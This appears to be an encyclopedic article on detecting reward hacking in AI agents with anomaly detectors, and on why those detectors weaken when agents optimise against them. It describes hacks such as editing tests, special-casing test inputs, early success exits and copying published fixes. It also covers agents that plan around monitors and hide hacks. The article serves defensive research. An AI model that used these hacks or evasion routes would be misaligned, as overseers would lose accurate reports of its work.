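# Anomaly detection as a safeguard against reward hacking, and why it weakens when capable agents optimise against it

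## Reward hacking, anomaly detectors and optimisation pressure

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores well on the measure its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. Anomaly detection uses statistics and machine learning to find observations that depart from what is normal. Banks use it to detect card fraud, and network operators use it to detect intruders. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed detecting reward hacking by comparing an AI system's behaviour with behaviour that people have checked and accepted, and raising a flag when the two differ too much. They warned that once training uses such a detector to remove bad behaviour, the AI system optimises against the detector, which then has to withstand that pressure.

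### A coding agent and its tests

An agent is an AI system that acts in pursuit of a task, usually over many steps. An agent that repairs software, for example, starts with a code repository and a description of a bug. Its language model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary code carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

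In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (a "run"), and the training algorithm updates the policy to make the actions in high-scoring runs more probable. For coding agents, the score usually comes from tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers take a real bug from a public project, restore the repository to its state just before the fix, and collect tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. A run earns its reward if the agent's final code passes those tests, which the agent does not see.

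The developers want a correct repair, which is the true reward. Passing the tests is the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in on which the agent trains. The two usually agree, but as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, checks of this sort reward the final result regardless of how the agent reached it. The agent can therefore pass by using hacks such as deleting or changing the tests, writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases, or making the program exit early with a signal of success. Gui studied another hack, in which the agent looks for a copy of the published fix instead of working one out. Nearly every model tried this on hard problems, even though Gui had removed the copies.

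Better tests help up to a point. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, shows the agent most of a problem's tests and withholds a random 30 per cent, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent. Code that merely reproduces the visible answers will tend to fail the withheld tests, but so will a genuine attempt that contains a bug. The withheld tests are also still only a proxy for correctness.

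### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It rests on the value of a policy, written *J*(π): the total reward that policy π earns in a run, on average, with later rewards discounted. A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

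*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Suppose the true reward is the fraction of bugs repaired, and the proxy is the fraction whose tests pass. Policy A repairs 60 bugs in 100 and passes the tests on exactly those 60. Policy B repairs 40, passes the tests on those, and games the tests on another 50. Switching from A to B raises the proxy from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers the true reward from 0.6 to 0.4, so the tests are a hackable proxy.

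A proxy can leave things out and still be safe in this sense. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more.

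This comfort depends on the robot having only a short list of fixed policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. Once the set includes every policy, random ones too, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives all policies the same value or both rank all policies identically. The argument is short for policies that can commit to a course at the start of a run. Suppose an unhackable pair has one policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and a weighted coin chooses between them, picking the best with probability λ. Any other policy equals some such mixture in proxy value and some such mixture in true value. If the first had λ = 0.7 and the second λ = 0.3, the mixture at λ = 0.5 would have less proxy value than that policy and more true value,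 so the pair would be hackable. The two λs must therefore be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank policies in the same order.

So nearly every proxy anyone would use is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard "clearly too restrictive", and the criticism is fair if the definition is meant to sort good proxies from bad ones. Under the later definition that came out of this criticism, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy must correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour, and it counts as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. With policy A as the reference, a test-maximising policy has hacked the tests if it repairs 40 bugs in 100, but not if it repairs 70 and cheats on the other 30, although a reviewer would object to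 those 30 runs.

Skalse and colleagues' definition establishes that the bad step exists, but not that training will find it. Detectors judge particular runs or policies, so research on detection tends to use "reward hacking" more loosely. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that pools eleven public datasets, uses the term for a system that achieves high measured reward without completing the intended task. By that standard the 30 runs are hacks, whatever the policy's average.

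### What an anomaly detector is

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. A working detector needs reference behaviour that defines what is normal, a score that measures departure from it, and a threshold above which the detector raises a flag. A common score is −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability density of observation *x* under normal behaviour, so rarer observations score higher.

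For the coding agent, reviewers might read a thousand repair runs and accept them as the reference. A statistical model of those runs then assigns a probability to each action in a new run, and a run full of improbable actions gets a high anomaly score. If the developers set the threshold so that 95 per cent of accepted runs score below it, the detector will flag about one in twenty acceptable runs, provided future work resembles the reference. Lowering the threshold catches more hacks but also stops more honest work. Ruff and colleagues also warn about contamination, in which unnoticed anomalies in the reference data widen the boundary of normality to include them, as would happen if the reviewers overlooked a hack.

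Anomaly detectors differ widely in what they measure. Pan and colleagues measure how far the agent's action probabilities differ from those of a trusted policy in the same situations. A trusted policy is one that people have checked and found acceptable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward model's internal representation of each response. It applies the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points relative to the cloud's spread, and reports that reward-hacked responses are outliers.

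Anomaly detection is easy to confuse with a classifier of known hacks, which learns from labelled examples of hacks and acceptable runs to tell them apart. Such a classifier works when future hacks resemble the labelled ones. Ruff and colleagues note that labelled anomalies seldom represent all anomalies, because anything that is not normal counts as one. *RH-Detect* likewise states that a strong result on one dataset gives limited reason to expect success on an unseen source.

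A rule that forbids named actions, such as writing to the test files, needs no training, takes little compute and behaves predictably, but it misses any hack that isn't on the list. Broadening the list can block legitimate work. Gui counts routine browsing of a repository's full history as ordinary engineering, even though that history can expose a later fix, so a ban on viewing it would stop honest runs along with dishonest ones.

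One reason to use anomaly detection is that developers cannot always check whether an agent has done what they wanted. Pan and colleagues observe that in applications such as traffic control the true reward may be visible "only sporadically or not at all". An expert can judge a software repair by reading it, but doing this for every run would take the effort that tests were meant to save. Another reason is that nobody can list future hacks in advance. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed a language model an action by which a coding agent retrieved the published fix, and asked the model to judge it. The model rated the action as routine and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing that exact exploit.

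Their alternative compares groups of runs, such as those of several models on one benchmark, and points human reviewers to actions that one group takes far more often than the others. It led them to a previously unknown flaw in a coding benchmark called Commit0 that let agents recover the original code. The tool had no prior description of the hack. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent. People still had to judge whether the unusual actions were cheating, since many distinctive habits are legitimate.

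### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 runs of the coding agent, and reviewers later establish that 100 of them were hacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of hacks that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. How much a reviewer should trust a flag also depends on how common hacks are. In this example, 80 of the 125 flags are correct. With the same two rates and 100 hacks among 10,000 runs, the detector would raise 575 flags, and 495 of them would be false alarms.

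Both rates also change with the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can hide a serious weakness. If nine hacks in ten outscore every acceptable run and the tenth scores below all of them, AUROC is 0.9, but no threshold will catch the tenth without also flagging every acceptable run. An agent that used only hacks of that last kind would reduce AUROC to zero.

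### Three sources of optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, selection or the agent's own planning favours higher-scoring behaviour. Researchers often measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as a policy's choices depart from those of the initial policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large model to stand in for the true reward, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and optimised language models to score highly on the smaller models. As optimisation increased, the true reward first rose and then fell.

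When the best of *n* finished outputs was selected, true reward followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. Under reinforcement learning, the form was *d*(α − β log *d*). Divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it for a similar effect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate the attainable gain to the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. The gain grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of that number, whichever is smaller. Once the logarithm is smaller, extra optimisation pressure adds no true reward and may reduce it.

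An anomaly detector is also a proxy, because a low score stands in for the absence of a hack. Optimisation pressure can break that relationship, just as it can break the link between tests and repairs. Whether it does depends on whether the pressure acts on the detector's score.

Choosing among finished runs is the mildest case. A developer might sample sixteen attempts at a repair and keep the one that passes the most tests, which favours hacks that fool the tests but not hacks that fool the detector. If the developer first discards every flagged run, any hack that remains is one the detector missed, like the 20 in the table. The problem is then adversarial only in a limited sense, because the policy has not changed and the choice can only turn up hacks that it already produces. The divergence also grows slowly with the number of attempts. Under the formula that Gao and colleagues use, log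 *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a thousand attempts give about 6 units and sixty thousand give about 10.

Training on a reward that includes the detector's output removes that limit. Suppose a run earns 1 if the tests pass and loses 1 if the detector flags it. An honest repair earns 1, a flagged hack earns 0, and an unflagged hack earns 1. On a bug that the agent cannot repair, only an unflagged hack earns a positive reward. Each update makes such runs more probable and later updates build on that change, so the policy can arrive at hacks that it would almost never have produced at the start, even without any intention to deceive. Pan and colleagues said detectors need adversarial robustness in this situation, meaning a stated level of performance that holds even when some process selects the inputs to make the detector fail. If the agent is trained on the test results alone, the detector's score has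 no effect on what it learns.

An agent can also optimise against a detector by reasoning about being watched. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use "situational awareness" to mean a policy's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including which behaviour its supervisors look for. A policy with enough situational awareness could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flawed reward only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo et al. add that penalising the misbehaviour supervisors catch may teach the policy which misbehaviour they miss. This was mostly a forecast when they wrote. Gui has since found coding models that recognise they are in a sandboxed benchmark and still try to hack it. This shows that the models have some situational awareness, but not that they use it to hide.

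Such an agent makes the detector's problem adversarial even if training never used the detector's verdict, because the agent searches for an unflagged hack within a single run. Wang and colleagues describe safeguards that operate only after training as "entirely free from the optimization pressure" that undermines measures during training. That is true of pressure from training updates, but not of pressure from an agent that plans around the safeguard. They themselves report that capable models increasingly hide reward hacking behind harmless-looking text.

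The source of optimisation pressure determines which test of a detector is informative. A static test uses behaviour that arose independently of the detector, and an adaptive test uses behaviour that some process has optimised against it. If a detector catches 80 per cent of hacks in a static test, a developer who picks runs by their test results alone can reasonably expect similar recall in use, as long as the hacks resemble those in the test. If an agent trains on the detector's verdict or plans around it, the 80 per cent figure describes recall only before the agent adapts.

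## Comparing an agent with a trusted one: the 2022 proposal and its results

Pan and colleagues arrived at the idea of a trusted policy through experiments on how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulated environments and trained agents on proxies that each differed from the true reward in one respect. Because they had both rewards, they could measure when a rising proxy score stopped meaning better behaviour, which developers can rarely do outside a simulator.

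### Four environments and nine proxies

In the traffic environment, the agent drives some of the cars on a road shared with simulated human drivers, and the designers want short journeys and smooth driving. In the pandemic environment, it sets lockdown levels for a simulated population and must balance health, economic and political costs. A third agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes, and a fourth plays the Atari game Riverraid, where it should score points while moving smoothly.

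Some proxies contain the right terms but give one of them too little weight. Others measure the wrong concept, such as speed instead of journey time, and one measures the right concept over too short a stretch of road.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | More capable agents lost true reward | Loss was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
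| Traffic | Speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Confuses health risk with cost | Yes | No |

The clearest example is a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on the average journey time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller policy networks let the car merge. Larger ones stop it on the ramp, because merging would slow the cars on the highway, which outnumber it. Suppose ten cars average 20 metres per second when the car merges. If it stops instead and the other nine speed up to 25, the average speed rises to 22.5 even though the tenth car never finishes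 its journey.

*Correlated Proxies* used the same traffic simulator and got the same kind of blocked ramp. A policy modelled on ordinary human driving scored −2,280 on the true reward, while the policy trained on average speed scored −57,380.

Pan and colleagues varied agents' capability by changing the size of the policy network, the length of training, how finely the agent could choose its actions, and how much noise there was in its observations. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. The other four proxies were also flawed, but did not produce this result over the range of agents tested. They may still be hackable, since training does not necessarily find a policy that exploits the flaw.

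### Why sudden shifts defeat extrapolation

In four of the five harmful cases, true reward dropped sharply once the agent passed some level of capability. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, because the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively at that point.

A developer might try to predict a fall in true reward by training small versions of an agent, plotting their true reward against size, and extrapolating. This can work when true reward declines gradually, since the small versions already show the start of the decline. It fails on the highway ramp, where networks below a certain size all merge and larger ones stop instead. Measurements of the smaller networks show only how well they merge, so they can't be used to predict the stopping. The proxy reward gives no warning either, because it rises when the behaviour switches.

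Hacking can also spread quickly during the training of a single model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking by language models, hacking rates started near zero and rose within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, peaking at 80 to 90 per cent in two Qwen models. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero, so one model's history would have been a poor guide to another's. However, in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) found that hacking by game-playing and control agents emerged gradually in 67 per cent of cases, suddenly in 24 per cent, and intermittently in the rest.

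Recent work also weakens the case against forecasting. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, and defined onset as the first training step at which at least half the sampled runs are hacks. A model's hacking rate before training did not determine its onset, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. But a simulator predicts onset much better than a line fitted to one variable. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups, with a relative error of 11.3 per cent. Estimating that median from five real runs of each set-up gave an error of 23.5 per cent.

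The simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other behaviour on each training problem, and learns from the small model's runs how they change. It can therefore forecast only hacks that researchers can already recognise and that appear in those runs. In the highway ramp task, the small policies did not hack, so the problem that Pan and colleagues raised remains. They proposed examining the larger policy itself instead of relying on forecasts.

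### How the Polynomaly benchmark works

Pan and colleagues named their benchmark Polynomaly. Each of its five tasks supplies one trusted policy and a collection of policies of unknown quality, and the detector has to separate the acceptable ones from the problematic ones. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network, since the earlier experiments had shown that such networks earn reasonable true reward without hacking. The baseline detectors work as follows:

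1. Run the simulation to produce rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions.
2. At each step, obtain the probabilities that the trusted policy and the unknown policy give to the available actions.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances from all the steps into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).
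5. Treat policies with high scores as suspicious.

The detectors use two distances. Write *p* for the trusted policy's action probabilities, *q* for the unknown policy's, and *m* for their average, so that *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

The Hellinger distance, as Pan and colleagues define it, is

H(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ (√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)².

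Both are zero when the two policies agree exactly. When they never choose the same action, the first reaches ln 2, about 0.693, and the second reaches 1. Most textbooks take the square root of the second expression.

Suppose a car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The trusted policy gives these actions probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the unknown policy gives them (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The averages are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). In the first sum, braking contributes 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.392, holding speed contributes nothing, and accelerating contributes 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = −0.139, for a total of 0.253. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence averages to 0.253 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). For the Hellinger distance, √0.7 − √0.1 is 0.520, and its square is 0.271. The formula adds this square twice and halves the total, so the result is also 0.271.

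Whether a detector uses the mean or the range of the distances across steps matters more than which distance measure it uses. A policy that matches the trusted one on 99 steps and differs by 0.253 on the hundredth has a mean distance of about 0.003 and a range of 0.253. A second policy that differs by 0.05 on every step has a mean of 0.05 and a range of zero. The second policy is far more suspicious when ranked by mean, but the first is more suspicious when ranked by range. Neither ranking is right in general, because a hack may consist of one decisive action or a slight bias throughout.

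### What the detectors achieved

Pan and colleagues report AUROC for three detectors as a percentage, so 50 per cent is chance level. They calculate it over whole policies instead of single runs.

| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merge, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
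| Traffic merge, speed for journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task. Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence does well on the traffic bottleneck but slightly worse than chance on the pandemic. The range of the Hellinger distance does well on the pandemic but is close to chance on one of the traffic tasks. Choosing the best detector for each task would give at least 71 per cent on every task, but that requires labelled hacks from the task, which an anomaly detector is meant to work without.

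The results are also imprecise, because each task has only 10 to 23 policies. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one problematic and one acceptable policy, that a detector orders correctly. The 88.9 per cent on the traffic bottleneck is 24 pairs out of 27, and the 45.2 per cent on the pandemic is 19 out of 42. One more correct pair would add 3.7 points to the first figure and 2.4 to the second. The 27 pairs come from 12 policies, three in one class and nine in the other. Each of the three appears in nine pairs, so a change in its score could move the result by up to 33 points. The benchmark shows that these detectors are unreliable across tasks, but it is too small to rank them.

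One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones. Leaving them out makes the policies easier to separate than they would be in use, where ambiguous cases also occur. A policy counts as "problematic" if its true reward is low for its group, which could include a policy that is merely bad at its task. The detector also gives one score to a whole policy, so a high score does not identify the runs that contain the hack.

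Polynomaly's most important limitation as a test of safeguards is that no agent trained against any of the three detectors. The agents trained only on their proxies, so the test is static, and its results do not show that any of the detectors has the adversarial robustness that Pan and colleagues require of a detector used in training.

### Better distances and their limits

Even before any agent tries to exploit it, a distance between action probabilities can be small when the outcomes are very different. *Correlated Proxies* shows this in the insulin environment, with a proxy that favours spending less on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, which keeps the action distance small, but these differences add up over time and the patient's glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

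The remedy in *Correlated Proxies* is to compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which grows very quickly when a policy often does things that the trusted policy rarely does. It comes with a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the trusted policy's behaviour, and measure each gain over the trusted policy in units of that reward's standard deviation there. Then

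true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)).

With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4 while the proxy gain stays at 1, this lower bound becomes negative, so it no longer rules out a loss. The bound also depends on *r*, which nobody can calculate without some knowledge of the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no distance based on action probabilities can give a general guarantee of this kind.

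The experiments there subtract the agent's distance from the trusted policy from its reward during training. In the insulin environment, the trusted policy had a true-reward score of −72,600. Penalising the chi-squared distance between action probabilities gave −74,800, and penalising the occupancy distance gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward. These results use the best penalty weight in each case, and identifying that weight again required the true reward.

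The penalty's weight has to be small enough for a genuine improvement to score higher than the trusted policy, and large enough for the improvement to score higher than a hack. Sometimes no weight meets both conditions. Suppose the improvement adds 10 to the proxy at a distance of 2 from the trusted policy, and the hack adds 40 at a distance of 5. The improvement scores higher than the trusted policy only if the weight is below 10/2 = 5, but it scores higher than the hack only if the weight is above (40 − 10)/(5 − 2) = 10.

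Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, searched for a workable weight on occupancy distances in four small grid environments. They repeated the search with ten training seeds, two distances and two methods of turning learned values into a policy. In one environment, no weight worked for any seed under any combination of distance and method. In another, a workable weight existed for 40 to 100 per cent of seeds, depending on the combination. Comparing states as well as actions fixes the insulin problem, but the distance still penalises a policy for improving as well as for hacking.

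### Detectors built on several features

Later detectors combine many measurements instead of relying on one distance. Shihab and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms in 15 environments, and three experts labelled 2,156 of the resulting episodes, of which 21.3 per cent were hacks. Six detectors then voted on each episode:

- one compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward with its normal value;
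- one tracks the correlation between the two rewards over 50-step windows;
- one learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags improbable ones;
- one applies a general anomaly-detection algorithm, Isolation Forest, to ten statistics of the reward signal;
- one flags scores outside the normal range;
- one looks for interference with the code that computes the reward.

Together they reached 81.7 per cent recall and 78.4 per cent precision (the share of flags that are correct). These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6 per cent. At that rate, if only one episode in a hundred were a hack, about 12 per cent of flags would be correct.

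Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, compare this ensemble with a close relative of the 2022 method. They trained a policy to imitate expert demonstrations and flagged episodes in which the agent diverged too far from it. The divergence detector had an F1 score of 0.705 against 0.800 for the ensemble. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

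Two of the six detectors use the true reward, whereas a distance between policies does not, so the result is less clear progress than it looks. These two also matter most. Removing either lowers the F1 score to about 0.76, while removing any of the other four lowers it by at most 0.013. Much of the ensemble's performance therefore depends on a quantity that developers usually cannot observe. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework requires a well-defined true objective.

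The ensemble also loses 10 to 15 points of F1 when its detectors train on one type of environment and run on another. Akter and colleagues examined 50 of its false alarms and found that new but legitimate strategies had triggered 42 per cent of them. In one case, a simulated robot tried running backwards early in training, which eventually improved its energy efficiency by 12 per cent.

### Evaluator stress tests

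Akter and colleagues also propose the evaluator stress test, which needs no trusted policy. It changes something that should not affect an output's score and checks whether the score changes anyway. If an agent's high reward disappears after a slight change to the simulator's physics, the agent was probably exploiting a bug. When another model judges a language model's answers, the test changes the formatting and keeps the content, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It separately changes the content and keeps the formatting.

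Let Δ_format be the average drop in the judge's score when the formatting changes, and Δ_content the average drop when the content changes. The test statistic is

*G* = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer if *G* exceeds 0.6. One good summary in the paper lost 0.08 when its formatting changed and 0.15 when its content changed, so *G* was about 0.35 and the summary passed. Akter and colleagues state that *G* lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither drop is negative. In their own example of gaming, the score rose by 0.12 when the content changed and fell by 0.31 when the formatting changed, which gives a value of about 1.6.

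The evidence for the stress test comes from language models. Akter and colleagues present 78.4 per cent precision and 81.7 per cent recall as their results for reinforcement learning, but Shihab and colleagues had already obtained those figures with the six-detector vote, which does not use the stress test. On 1,200 language-model answers labelled by people, Akter and colleagues give headline figures of 74.2 per cent precision and 78.6 per cent recall for a detector that combines the stress test with two others. These figures match the result for just one task and one judge, summarisation scored by GPT-4. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7 and 75.2 per cent for the full set. Removing the stress test lowers the combined detector's F1 from 0.734 to 0.694, so the test contributes something that the other two do not.

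The stress test's contribution is narrow, because someone has to decide in advance which features should not matter. Akter and colleagues assembled 450 answers that gamed the judge through confident falsehoods, flattering agreement or invented citations rather than formatting. The stress test alone caught between 11 and 18 per cent of each kind. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores caught 67 to 71 per cent, but that also relies on people to supply a better measure of quality. An anomaly detector built on a trusted policy at least does not require anyone to identify the hack, or the features behind it, in advance.

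Unlike the 2022 benchmark, this work includes a test of evasion. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models that had a description of the stress test, its recall fell from 78.6 to 68.7 per cent and its false-positive rate rose from 5.1 to 12.3 per cent. A combination of all three detectors with a judge prompted to resist gaming did better under evasion, with recall of 74.3 per cent. Without evasion, the stress-test framework and the same kind of judge had recall of 79.1 per cent. Giving a model a description of a detector still puts less pressure on it to evade than rewarding it for avoiding detection over thousands of updates.

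## Why unusual behaviour and reward hacking are different things

An agent can behave very differently from a trusted policy and still do what the designers wanted, or it can hack the reward while behaving much as that policy would.

### The four combinations

For the coding agent, the possibilities look like this:

| | Acceptable | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The agent corrects a faulty condition and reruns the tests, as most accepted runs do | The agent treats the test inputs as special cases, as many accepted runs did without the reviewers noticing |
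| Unusual | The agent replaces a faulty routine with a correct algorithm that no accepted run contains | The agent makes the program exit early with a signal of success, which no accepted run does |

An anomaly detector flags unusual runs. This works well when honest runs are mostly usual and hacks are mostly unusual, which is sometimes the case. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running. A plane that never moves would stand out against any reference set of ordinary play.

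A hack can also look normal. Opryshko and colleagues cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If a model of normal rewards has already learned to value boosts, a safeguard that relies on it will not reject policies that exploit them. Lowering the detection threshold helps little, because a hack that looks normal gets no higher an anomaly score than honest work.

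Their Box Moving environment shows how similar a hack and a legitimate new behaviour can be. The agent is supposed to move a box upwards. In both versions of the environment, after some initial training, it finds a cell that gives a reward of +5, which it has never encountered before. In one version, collecting the reward repeatedly pushes the box down, so it is a hack. In the other, collecting it does not interfere with moving the box up, so the agent should take it.

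Hacks are also harder to detect in long runs, where they may be a tiny part of otherwise normal work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 169 runs in which research agents hack, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with hacks inserted by the researchers. The median run contains 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. If one hacking command among 264 has an anomaly score 10 units above the rest, the run's average score rises by only 0.04. Using the run's highest score avoids this dilution, but honest runs contain odd commands too. If one honest command in a thousand crosses the threshold, independently of the others, the detector will flag about 23 per cent of 264-command honest runs.

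### The novelty argument

The gap between unusual behaviour and hacking leads to an argument that anomaly detection will get worse as agents improve, even if no agent ever tries to evade it:

1. The reference behaviour comes from weaker or older agents.
2. More capable agents find legitimate solutions that the reference lacks, and these solutions score as anomalies.
3. Reviewers can examine only a limited number of flags.
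4. Developers therefore raise the threshold as agents improve, and more hacks fall below it.

The claim about the reference is true by design in the 2022 benchmark, where the trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks. More generally, people can only check behaviour that an agent has already produced.

Opryshko and colleagues provide evidence that useful learning moves an agent away from its reference. In three simulated-robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse than policies that continued. In Box Moving, they also tried discarding every experience whose reward differed too much from the predicted reward, in effect using an anomaly detector as a filter. This removed legitimate information along with the hacks, and the agent never reached the best performance.

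If a company runs its agent 10,000 times a day and its reviewers can examine 100 flags a day, the false-positive rate cannot exceed about 1 per cent for them to keep up. Even 100 may be optimistic, because the median run in *Aligning Autoresearch* is over a million characters long and would take about 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute, although a reviewer could go straight to the flagged command. Language models could do some of the reviewing, but one that judged from the agent's record alone had a false-positive rate of 62.5 per cent in a sample of 40 runs in *BenchShield* (2026).

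Suppose the anomaly scores of honest runs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of hacks follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of honest runs and 75 per cent of hacks. If a more capable agent's novel solutions raise the mean for honest runs to 1, the same threshold flags about 9 per cent of them. A threshold of 3.33 brings that back to 1 per cent but flags only 37 per cent of hacks.

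The calculation assumes that the hacks' scores stay where they were, which the four steps don't mention. If the more capable agent's hacks also become more unusual, and their mean score rises from 3 to 4, recall stays at 75 per cent. Either could happen. Changing a test file looks much the same whichever agent does it, but a more capable agent may find hacks that look like nothing in the reference. The novelty argument therefore doesn't prove that recall must fall, but developers should measure the risk that it will.

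### What the replies cost

Developers can refresh the reference by reviewing the new agent's runs and adding the acceptable ones. This stops honest techniques from counting as anomalies once they become common, but it takes reviewers' time and risks adding hacks they overlook. Suppose they read 1,000 runs, of which 20 are hacks, and catch 16. The refreshed reference contains 984 runs, including four hacks. If all four use the same trick, it appears in 0.4 per cent of the reference, so a detector tuned to flag only rarer behaviour will miss it.

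Opryshko and colleagues obtained clean reference data for their grid environments by removing the opportunity to hack. This works only for opportunities the developers already know about. For the robot tasks, they used random behaviour, which was unlikely to trigger the hacks, but random commands would make a poor reference for software repair.

Another response is to compare each run only with other attempts at the same task, so that an unfamiliar task doesn't make every run look strange. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses a related method, in which a language model is given a cluster of runs and asked to list the positions of the outliers, summarise the cluster's patterns and describe any hacking. The model can therefore use its own understanding of hacking as well as the comparison between runs.

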